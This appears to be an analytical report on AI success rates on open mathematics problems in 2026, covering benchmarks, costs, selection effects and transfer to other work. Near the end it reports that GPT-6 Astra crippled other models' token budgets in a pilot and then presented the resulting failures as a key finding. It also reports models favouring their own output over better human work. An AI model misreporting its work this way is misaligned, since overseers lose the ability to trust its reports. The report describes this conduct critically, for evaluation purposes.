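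Another DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had solved nine Erdős problems, but here too the number fully solved is smaller. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent worked through all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had put in a public library, and it settled nine of them, or 2.5 per cent. Some statements cover only one part or a variant of a problem, and the nine belong to seven problems. The agent unambiguously solved four of these, the answer to a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two are still open.

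Epoch AI set up FrontierMath: Open Problems to supply a denominator, but outsiders can no longer compute a success rate from it. The collection had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, and its change log, published by Epoch AI, shows how the contents and the scoring have changed:

- On 27 June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website.
- In July it removed the hypergraph problem that had been the collection's first AI solution, because in hindsight the problem was not notable enough. It also removed two problems whose checking programs might have missed correct answers.
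- On 12 August it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668 × 668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude.
- By mid-September it had removed another problem because the counterexample, if there is one, might be too large for its program to check.
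- On 16 September, along with the "human + AI" label, it suggested treating such cases as AI solutions wherever an analysis allows only two categories. For anyone who follows this advice, the number of AI solutions went up that day without a new solution.

Each change is defensible, and removing weak problems makes the remaining ones a better test. But removing a problem after an AI system has solved it removes a success from the record. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system could score only 60 to 90 per cent. Only OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs, which lets it test its models on the collection in private.

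### Problems that already have a solution

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from the contributors' own research. Each problem has a short proof that the contributors have never published or posted online, so a model cannot have memorised it. These are not open problems, because the contributors have already solved them.

For the first batch, in February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published the attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). At least two of those problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

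First Proof (2026) ran the third batch between 2 and 5 October. Five systems, working without human input, each had 24 hours to solve ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system scored higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the results.

The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten for $1,888. It is a harness, meaning software that calls a model many times, splits the work into steps and checks the results. Its model, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions therefore cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI developed and published for anyone to run, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Between them, the five systems solved every problem.

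In the second batch, ProofCouncil had solved seven problems for $3,200 and OpenAI's model five for $117, so results improved while costs fell. But the batches contained different problems, and only ten each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of ten is 56 to 99.7 per cent, and for seven out of ten it is 35 to 93 per cent.

First Proof's headline scores measure only correctness. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition.

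### What OpenAI has disclosed

Developers have not released their strongest systems, so the only counts for those systems come from the developers themselves. OpenAI has gradually disclosed more. In August it described its ten results as "a selection" and said that the tokens (the units of text a model produces) for the solutions it had found cost roughly $2,000. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts failed or what they cost.

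On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from unnamed "inside sources" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. That would be a success rate of 2 per cent, and if each failure cost as much as a success, it would raise the cost per solution from $200 to $10,000. The similarity to Epoch AI's result for Astra makes the rumour plausible but does not confirm it.

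*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes one effort in unusual detail. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six open ones and a few other important problems. Groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages, tried different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.

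OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the six and moved agents to it from the others. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of around 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the start. The agents had produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

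OpenAI solved one of the six problems, but it cut short its work on the other five when a better prospect appeared, so 17 per cent is not a meaningful success rate. The effort does show that an average can hide a large amount of computing. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports a company statement that most of the October results needed only one agent each.

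OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted for its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000. Of these, 372 have results, or 9.3 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. The success rate for full solutions is therefore about 234 out of 4,000, or 5.9 per cent. The few papers OpenAI has withdrawn hardly affect the 9.3 and 5.9 per cent figures.

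The 9.3 per cent solve rate is based on 4,000 attempts, so chance adds little uncertainty (the 95 per cent interval is 8.4 to 10.2 per cent). How OpenAI chose the problems matters far more, and the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contains no selection criteria. Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems", and 90 of the 372 solved problems are on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The collection therefore was not limited to obscure problems. But if staff left out problems that looked hopeless, or included many similar ones that a single method could solve, the rate would be higher than for open problems in general.

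The cost figures also leave out failed attempts. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If each failure cost the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The true amount may be higher, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may continue to the limit when it does not, as Astra did in its failed benchmark attempts. At least one result, the 7/8 theorem on the zeta function, also cost much more than average, and OpenAI says it did not come from its standard procedure.

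Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with 45 per cent, which they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a social media post. This figure probably comes from a chart OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), the chart showed the internal model reaching a peak pass rate of nearly 48 per cent on a selected set of open problems, about three times Astra's best. The figures do not match exactly, but both describe OpenAI's internal model in September.

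The 45 per cent figure is a best result on a set that OpenAI had picked, while the 9 per cent figure covers a much larger collection, so the fall does not mean that the model got worse within a month. The October count, from the same developer, suggests that the model can solve about one open problem in eleven, or one in seventeen if only full solutions count. Someone who saw only the September chart might conclude that it could solve about half.

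### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The table below converts the main results into the number of failures for each success.

| Test | System | Problems tried | Solved | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 33 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Each of four other models | 68 | 0 | No successes |
| Erdős problems listed as open, December 2025 | Gemini-based system | 700 | 13, of which 5 new | 53, or 139 counting only new solutions |
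| Formal statements of Erdős problems | DeepMind's proof-search agent | 353 | 9 | 38 |
| First Proof, third batch | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 0.4 |
| First Proof, third batch | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| October release | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 10, or 16 counting only full solutions |

Astra's success rate varies widely with the type of problem. It scores 98 per cent on Tier 4 of the original FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard questions with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It solved 70 per cent of the First Proof problems, at best about 16 per cent of OpenAI's selected open problems, and 3 per cent of Bloom's. A model is much more likely to solve a problem that somebody has already solved in 12 pages than one that specialists have failed to solve for decades, even if both are new to the model.

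The success rate was 1.9 per cent in the DeepMind study and 2.9 per cent in Astra's run on Bloom's list. The rates are close because Astra is a stronger model but faced harder problems. Most of DeepMind's problems were much easier, and Bloom removed the obscure questions that had produced DeepMind's successes. Astra would presumably have solved far more than 13 of DeepMind's 700 problems.

The tests also differ in what they accept. First Proof's referees read ordinary mathematical writing and can ask for revisions to a flawed proof. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit until Lean accepts the whole proof, so a model may find a correct argument but score nothing because it runs out of money while writing it in Lean. The unit distance proof is so long in Lean that a model that rediscovered it under the benchmark's rules might well have scored nothing. The October count is more lenient because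 it includes special cases, which earn no credit on FrontierMath Erdős. Nor does that benchmark give credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often treat such a result as enough to close the question.

Budgets range from about $4 a problem for Astra in First Proof to $300 in FrontierMath Erdős. Giving every system $300 would not make their success rates comparable, because how much extra money helps depends on the problem. Spending $363 on Bloom's problem 548 produced a solution in one attempt out of three, but two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems produced none.

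The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's 3 per cent is for a pre-release model from the summer of 2026, and by September OpenAI had a model with about three times Astra's success rate on problems the company chose itself. That ratio may not hold for Bloom's list, because no comparable result exists for the newer model.

The right rate to use depends on the claim. If a developer says its system can help with the short technical results that come up in a mathematician's own research, the relevant evidence is the First Proof scores, which are high. If the claim is that the system can solve a famous problem chosen by someone else, Bloom's list is the better guide. The best model tested on that list failed 33 times for each success and cost about $10,000 per solution.

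## Do the solutions cluster on long-open problems?

In 2026, AI solutions to famous problems came far closer together than chance would explain. It is harder to tell whether AI systems solve a larger share of old, famous problems than of other problems, because developers rarely publish the problems their systems failed to solve. The limited evidence suggests that solutions cluster on famous problems rather than old ones. The early concentration of solutions in combinatorics and number theory had largely disappeared by October.

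### Two Millennium Prize problems in one year

Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open in January 2026. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. From 2000 to 2025 these problems had a solve rate of about 0.63 per cent a year. Suppose that rate still applied and the problems were independent of one another. With *p* = 0.0063, the chances for 2026 were then:

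- (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.9628 for no solution,
- 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.0366 for exactly one, and
- the remaining 0.0006, or about 6 in 10,000, for two or more.

That is low enough to reject the joint assumption that solutions are independent and come at the old rate. The figure is uncertain, because the old rate rests on Perelman's solution alone. At 3.5 per cent, the highest rate compatible with the earlier record, the chance of two or more is 1.7 per cent. The figure also treats 2026 as if it had been singled out in advance. At the old rate, the chance that at least one of the 27 years from 2000 to 2026 would bring two solutions is about 1.6 per cent. The coincidence is still unlikely after either correction alone.

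The calculation cannot show which of the two assumptions failed. If AI had raised each problem's chance of being solved to one in three, two or more solutions would be likely (65 per cent) even if the problems were independent. The calculation also cannot show whether AI favours old problems, because all six are old and famous and there are no newer ones to compare them with.

More direct evidence suggests that the two solutions were not independent. OpenAI set one model to work on all six problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other five. The same model then produced the October release, which TechSpot says included advances related to three of the five Millennium problems still open. One of these was the theorem that no zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8, and Alpöge's timeline for his own proof starts on the day of that release. *The stochastic parrots have apparently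 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, where someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, given what AI had already proved about the zeros.

### When the proofs were written

OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, but the release date alone doesn't tell us when they were found. Each paper is in a folder with a date in its name. Ten papers are linked from Aaronson's post on the release, the analysis by Leech and colleagues, and a post by the probabilist Häggström (2026), *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*. Their folder dates run from 23 September to 7 October. These may be the dates of the write-ups rather than the discoveries, and ten papers that commentators found notable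 are not a random sample. Still, OpenAI's model was new at the start of September, so it probably found most of the proofs within about five weeks rather than over a year.

Then in November, an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, about when quantum computers can greatly outdo ordinary ones. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says that long-standing problems are now "dropping like flies", and that there are too many for him to write about each one.

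On 23 November, three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture, from the late 1970s, is that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* table must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. The different exponents suggest that the companies found different proofs. Their models may have become able to solve the problem at about the same time, or one company may have held back a finished proof until the other published.

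A day later, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly like *n*^ω. The school method gives ω = 3, Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many specialists were confident that ω was 2. The October release included a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and the new paper proves that it is at least 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

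### A threshold model of bursts

Bursts like these do not need a separate explanation for each problem. Suppose that each problem has a difficulty and each AI system an ability, measured on the same scale, and that a system solves exactly those problems whose difficulty is below its ability. When a better system arrives, it solves all the problems that were too hard for the previous system but are within its own ability. No more are solved until the next better system arrives. Bloom predicted this pattern for Epoch AI's collection, with each new model bringing a batch of solutions.

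OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for the October release. If the difficulties of 4,000 problems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a system with ability *a* solves the share Φ(*a*), the area under the curve to the left of *a*. At *a* = −2.0 the share is 2.3 per cent, or 91 problems. At *a* = −1.32 it is 9.3 per cent, or 374 problems. A single improvement of about two-thirds of a standard deviation therefore produces 283 new solutions.

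Both shares are close to real ones. OpenAI solved 9.3 per cent of its problems in October, and the rumour about its August results implies 2 per cent. The rumour comes from Persiflage (2026), *OpenAI, updated*, where Calegari called it "within the expected range" but did not know how well placed his source was. The August and October problems came from different lists, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much OpenAI's models improved in between.

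In the model, steady improvement can also look like acceleration. Raising ability by 0.1 adds 24 solutions when starting from −2.0 but 71 when starting from −1.32, because the bell curve is higher at −1.32 and each small step therefore reaches more problems. A growing number of solutions is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are improving faster.

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a blog's collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, includes a case that fits. Xiaolei Wu had often asked ChatGPT whether Thompson's group *F* is amenable (roughly, whether one can take a fair average over all its elements). He never got an answer, and supposed that he lacked the newest model or enough tokens. OpenAI's internal model proved that the group is not amenable.

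In other respects, the model is too simple. It doesn't account for luck, even though Astra solved problem 1 on Bloom's list in only two of four attempts. It treats ability as a property of the AI system, but a larger budget or an expert's guidance can also make a problem solvable. It also assumes that solving one problem has no effect on solving the next.

The October papers often build on one another or share methods. Leech and colleagues point out that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. Four other papers in the release cite the 7/8 theorem. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts, was stunned to recognise a favourite trick of his own, and two papers in which he or others had used it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be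 farther apart". A statistical test that treats the 372 results as independent would therefore exaggerate how surprising the release was.

### Old problems or famous ones?

The ten August results cannot show whether AI is better at old problems than at new ones, because OpenAI selected only problems that had been stuck for at least a decade.

The October release is more informative, because there is a count of the problems tried. According to Leech and colleagues, its results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model solved 18 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent (282) of the other 3,500 problems it tried. If it tried fewer of the 500, the gap would be wider, because the 90 successes would come from fewer attempts. On these figures, the model solved the top-ranked problems at least twice as often as the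 rest.

This result is surprising, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. The 372 results include partial ones, and OpenAI did not use the same procedure for every problem. The 7/8 theorem, for example, did not come from its standard procedure. An AI system may also rank problems with a large literature higher, and those could be the easiest for a model trained on that literature. Finally, the figures are about importance rather than age, and although important problems are often old, so are thousands of unimportant ones.

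The Erdős problems are all at least thirty years old, but AI systems first solved the ones that had been neglected. According to Epoch AI, Bloom had counted three to five significant solutions by August, few compared with the many minor ones. So in the first half of 2026, AI solved mostly old problems that few people had worked on. The October release, by contrast, included solutions to several problems that Häggström had worked hard on in the 1990s and early 2000s without success. These were in percolation theory, the study of how random connections join up into large networks.

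AI may have solved many old problems because such problems suit it. Mathematicians have developed many tools since Erdős posed his questions, and when Bloom began his catalogue he hoped that techniques unknown to Erdős would resolve the more obscure ones, Quanta Magazine reports. A model trained on most of the literature may use a tool from one field to answer an old question in another, as happened with the unit distance conjecture. Specialists may also have given up on these problems. An anonymous insider quoted by thezvi joked that when an AI solves a problem in one's own field, usually only one person had tried seriously in the past ten years.

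However, many attempts to solve an old problem have failed, so it should on average be harder than a new one. That holds for AI only if the same problems are hard for AI and for people. If difficulty for AI were unrelated to difficulty for people, a problem from 1926 would be no harder for an AI system than one from 2026. The system could then solve far more old problems than mathematicians used to, without any special talent for them.

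The other explanation is that developers aim at famous problems. The mathematician Trefor Bazett, in an article in Asia Times, calls the Erdős list a tempting place to start for any AI company that wants to show what it can do. Jared Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI companies saw Bloom's site as a ready-made benchmark. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes. That is at least a thousand times Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of the cost of the average October result. With that difference in effort, the famous problem might be solved first even if it were much harder.

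Outsiders would need the list of failed attempts to tell the two explanations apart, because both could produce the same number of solutions to old problems. Suppose a developer tries 800 old problems and 200 new ones and announces 80 solutions to old problems. If it also solved 20 of the new ones, its success rate was 10 per cent for both groups, and old problems dominate the announcement only because the developer tried more of them. If it solved just five new ones, its success rate was 10 per cent on old problems and 2.5 per cent on new ones, so old problems do suit the system better.

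A useful list would give, for every problem tried:

- the year somebody posed it,
- a measure of fame fixed before the attempt, such as the number of earlier papers that cite it,
- its field,
- the number of attempts and the computing spent, including on failures, and
- the outcome.

Statisticians could then compare old and new problems in the same field at the same budget. OpenAI's total of 4,000 lets them calculate only the overall success rate. Henry Wilton, a specialist in group theory, complained in Proofs and Prompts that the company had not shared fundamental information about how it chose the problems or how often it failed.

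There are enough new problems for such a comparison. The newsletter dlscience introduced OpenConjecture, a collection of 890 conjectures from papers that appeared between 2 February and 17 March 2026. A developer could run one model on these and on 890 long-open problems, with the same budget for each. If problems that are harder for people are also harder for AI, the model should solve fewer of the older ones. Equal success rates would suggest that difficulty for AI is unrelated to difficulty for people, and a higher rate on the older problems would mean that AI has an advantage on them.

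### Fields and kinds of result

Until the summer of 2026, most AI successes were in a few fields. Quanta Magazine attributes the run of Erdős solutions mainly to the problems being largely in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory (the study of networks), which have been more accessible to language models than other fields. Bazett wrote in the same period that graph theory had been particularly amenable to AI, while other fields seemed quite resistant.

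The October results came from most broad areas of mathematics. Wu found that the list's section on group theory contained "almost all the major open problems in my field", though not the Whitehead conjecture, which was still open. He found more in the section on topology, the study of shapes that may bend and stretch. Häggström links to five papers on random networks. Results in theoretical computer science included the Unique Games Conjecture in October and VP ≠ VNP in November. So resistance in July was a poor predictor of resistance three months later.

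Nobody can yet say which fields AI is best at, because there is no count of attempts by field. There is also little data on how open problems are distributed across fields. In OpenConjecture, combinatorics has the most conjectures, followed by number theory and algebraic geometry, so an AI system that was equally good at every field would still solve more problems in combinatorics than in most other fields. The five papers on random networks may also reflect a shared method or one OpenAI employee's interest in the subject.

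Counterexamples make up a smaller part of the record than many people expected. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. Most of the others are general arguments, which counts against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by trying many objects until one refutes a conjecture. It is unclear whether 21 per cent is high or low for mathematics, because nobody seems to have counted how often people settle open problems with counterexamples.

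AI use has spread through mathematics well beyond the famous problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial part of the research. Most of these papers are about problems too obscure for news coverage. The figures depend on voluntary disclosure, and some of the rise may come from changes in what people disclose. Still, they suggest that headlines about conjectures from 1859 and 1946 make the gains look more concentrated on old problems than they are. The share of preprints acknowledging AI is probably well above 25 per cent now, since it rose sixfold between April and August.

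### Sweeping long lists

In 2025 Terence Tao described how such a burst might happen. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI systems would soon be able to work through thousands of conjectures in the literature, and that the world would see thousands of them "suddenly being solved", including a few high-profile ones. He expected the early gains to come from the easiest cases. He thought the most famous problems would probably remain unsolved, because dozens of mathematicians had already tried the standard techniques on them.

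A sweep produces headlines even if the AI system is no better at famous problems than at others. If a field has 20 famous problems and the system has a 9.3 per cent chance of solving each, independently, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.907²⁰, or about 86 per cent. A sweep also finds the problems that are easy for that particular system, and some of these turn out to be famous, though nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. The October sweep went beyond what Tao described, however, because in group theory it solved most of the best-known problems, not just a few easy ones.

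The Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks of expert-guided work and Navier–Stokes took thousands of agents, so neither was solved in a routine sweep across many problems. Both cases fit Tao's view that routine attempts can't solve the most famous problems, but they also show that a developer willing to put more resources into one problem can still solve it.

Once someone announces a solution, other AI systems often find one quickly, as Claude Fable did with five of the ten August problems. Both Fable and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol have also found non-sofic groups in ordinary chat sessions, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Thezvi infers that there had been an "overhang" of proofs that existing models could have found if someone had asked. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi also quotes, suspected that Astra was not a great leap beyond Sol and that the August release came from a concerted effort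 to get results out of it.

Anyone who knows that an AI can solve a problem can skip most of the search. If the rumour about August is right and OpenAI tried 500 problems to solve ten, anyone who retries only those ten avoids the 490 failures and needs one-fiftieth as many attempts per solution. A published result also shows whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, which helps a great deal when most people believe the wrong answer, as they did about the unit distance conjecture.

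In the threshold model, a burst of solutions comes when ability rises, but with an overhang it comes when somebody goes looking, which may be months later. Fable's five successes show that at least part of the August burst came from an overhang. They do not show that Fable is half as good as Astra, because Alpöge gave it only problems that Astra had already solved. A fair comparison would also include problems Astra failed to solve, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which those were.

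### Will the backlog run out?

If AI systems are working through a backlog, the bursts must eventually end. The threshold model shows how they would end for a fixed list of 4,000 problems if ability kept rising in steps of 0.68 standard deviations.

| Ability | Share solved | Total solved | New solutions in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 2.3% | 91 | (starting point) |
| −1.32 | 9.3% | 374 | 283 |
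| −0.64 | 26.1% | 1,044 | 670 |
| 0.04 | 51.6% | 2,064 | 1,020 |
| 0.72 | 76.4% | 3,057 | 993 |
| 1.40 | 91.9% | 3,677 | 620 |

If difficulty follows a bell curve, the bursts grow until about half the problems are solved and then shrink, so the October release was an early burst with larger ones to come. But the bell curve is an assumption. Perhaps a tenth of the problems are easy for AI and the rest are much harder. Results up to October would have looked the same, but the next improvements in ability would bring hardly any solutions. Epoch AI's 172 failed attempts on Bloom's list are at least compatible with such a gap.

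The weeks after October point the other way. On three occasions an AI system proved part of a result and the rest followed within months:

- In August OpenAI published a lower bound for computing the permanent that fell well short of VP ≠ VNP. Proofs of the full conjecture came in November.
- The October release excluded zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. The Riemann proof excluded the rest six weeks later.
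- The October release gave the upper bound for matrix multiplication, and OpenAI found the matching lower bound in seven weeks.

The problems left open in these three cases were later solved, whereas a backlog of easy cases would leave behind problems that stay unsolved. The three cases are not a fair sample, because people notice partial results more once somebody has completed them. They still show that a problem can quickly become easier after the first advance.

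Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August, as quoted by thezvi, that the company had not spent much on each problem and could go much further with more computing. Calegari, writing as Persiflage in his first thoughts on the Riemann proof, expects many results of similar significance if AI improves as much over the next year as it did over the last.

The supply of open problems is large. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* contains 14,865 of them, nearly four times as many as OpenAI tried. Bespoke Labs built the collection in a two-day sprint, though, and the quality is probably uneven. Mathematicians also keep adding more problems. The 890 conjectures in OpenConjecture came from about six weeks of papers, a rate of about 7,000 a year.

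A problem posed today won't count as long-open until 2036. If AI systems solve new conjectures within a year or two, few will stay open that long. The number of famous open problems could therefore fall while the total number of open problems keeps rising. Wilton regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a measure of progress.

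People may also stop working on the remaining problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. If many others do the same, people working without AI will solve fewer problems, and the solve rates of earlier decades will become a less useful guide to what would have happened without AI.

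## Do gains on open problems carry over to other work?

Gains on open problems partly carry over to other work. The models that solve hard open problems are also better than their predecessors at programming, some office work and parts of biology, but they are much less reliable in those areas. Mathematics may be a special case, because it suits both how AI systems are trained and how developers use them.

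### What is unusual about mathematics

Computers can mark a great deal of mathematics, which is useful first of all in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. A simple version gives each right attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0, then subtracts the average. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so each right attempt counts +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve and that a program can mark, and mathematics has many of these.

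The same checks also help after training. A model can make many attempts at a proof in parallel, using little compute for each. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts produce at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent, and Lean can identify it. A reviewer who replaced Lean would have to read all 500 answers. If the reviewer wrongly accepted one in twenty of the incorrect answers, about 25 would pass along with the roughly five correct ones, so only one accepted answer in six would be correct.

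Nor does a proof need a laboratory. The times below are rough.

| Work | What settles whether the result is good | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean | Minutes to hours |
| Software | Automated tests, which cover only part of what users want | Seconds to hours |
| Protein that binds to a target | Laboratory test | Days to weeks |
| Research plan or article | Experienced people, who may disagree | Hours |
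| Drug | Clinical trials | Years |

The contrast exists even within mathematics. In First Proof, Astra did better on correctness than on citations, perhaps because a program can reward a correct proof more easily than it can reward a fair account of earlier work.

### Mathematics and software

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software. So the best model at mathematics was not the best at programming. Since a computer can check much of the work in both fields, machine checking cannot fully explain why models do better in one than the other, and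 what each developer chooses to train for presumably matters too. Epoch AI had already found in May that most generations of Claude did better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would predict.

These gaps are small compared with the overall rise. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At that pace, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about four months of progress, if the two versions of the index are comparable. Differences of a point or two mean little, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Fable 5.1's score on the general index was 166.

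*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

### Work without an answer key

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, so they may exaggerate how well gains carry over. To get closer to ordinary work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

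The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. No automatic check would have caught this mistake, because the code ran and the numbers were right.

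Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent. The two roughly tie on the general index, so that index, which is built mostly from gradable benchmarks, did not reflect the 17-point difference in office work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

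The result of "none" is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task before the October trial on the grounds that Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A test that drops tasks once a model can do them will always make AI look incapable. The trial also covers the work of a single research group with high standards, and results depend heavily on the standard used. In an MIT study of workplace tasks described by Fortune (2026), models from late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits about 65 per cent of the time, but their chance of reaching a "superior" standard never exceeded 50 per cent.

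GPT-6 Astra, which had disproved a conjecture of Erdős, performed unevenly in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. On long office assignments, its analysis was better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation was worse. In a test of factual knowledge, Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of saying that it did not know, on 51 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. This hallucination rate was 92 per cent for Sol.

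### Twice as fast at what?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

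The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with the research explained about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

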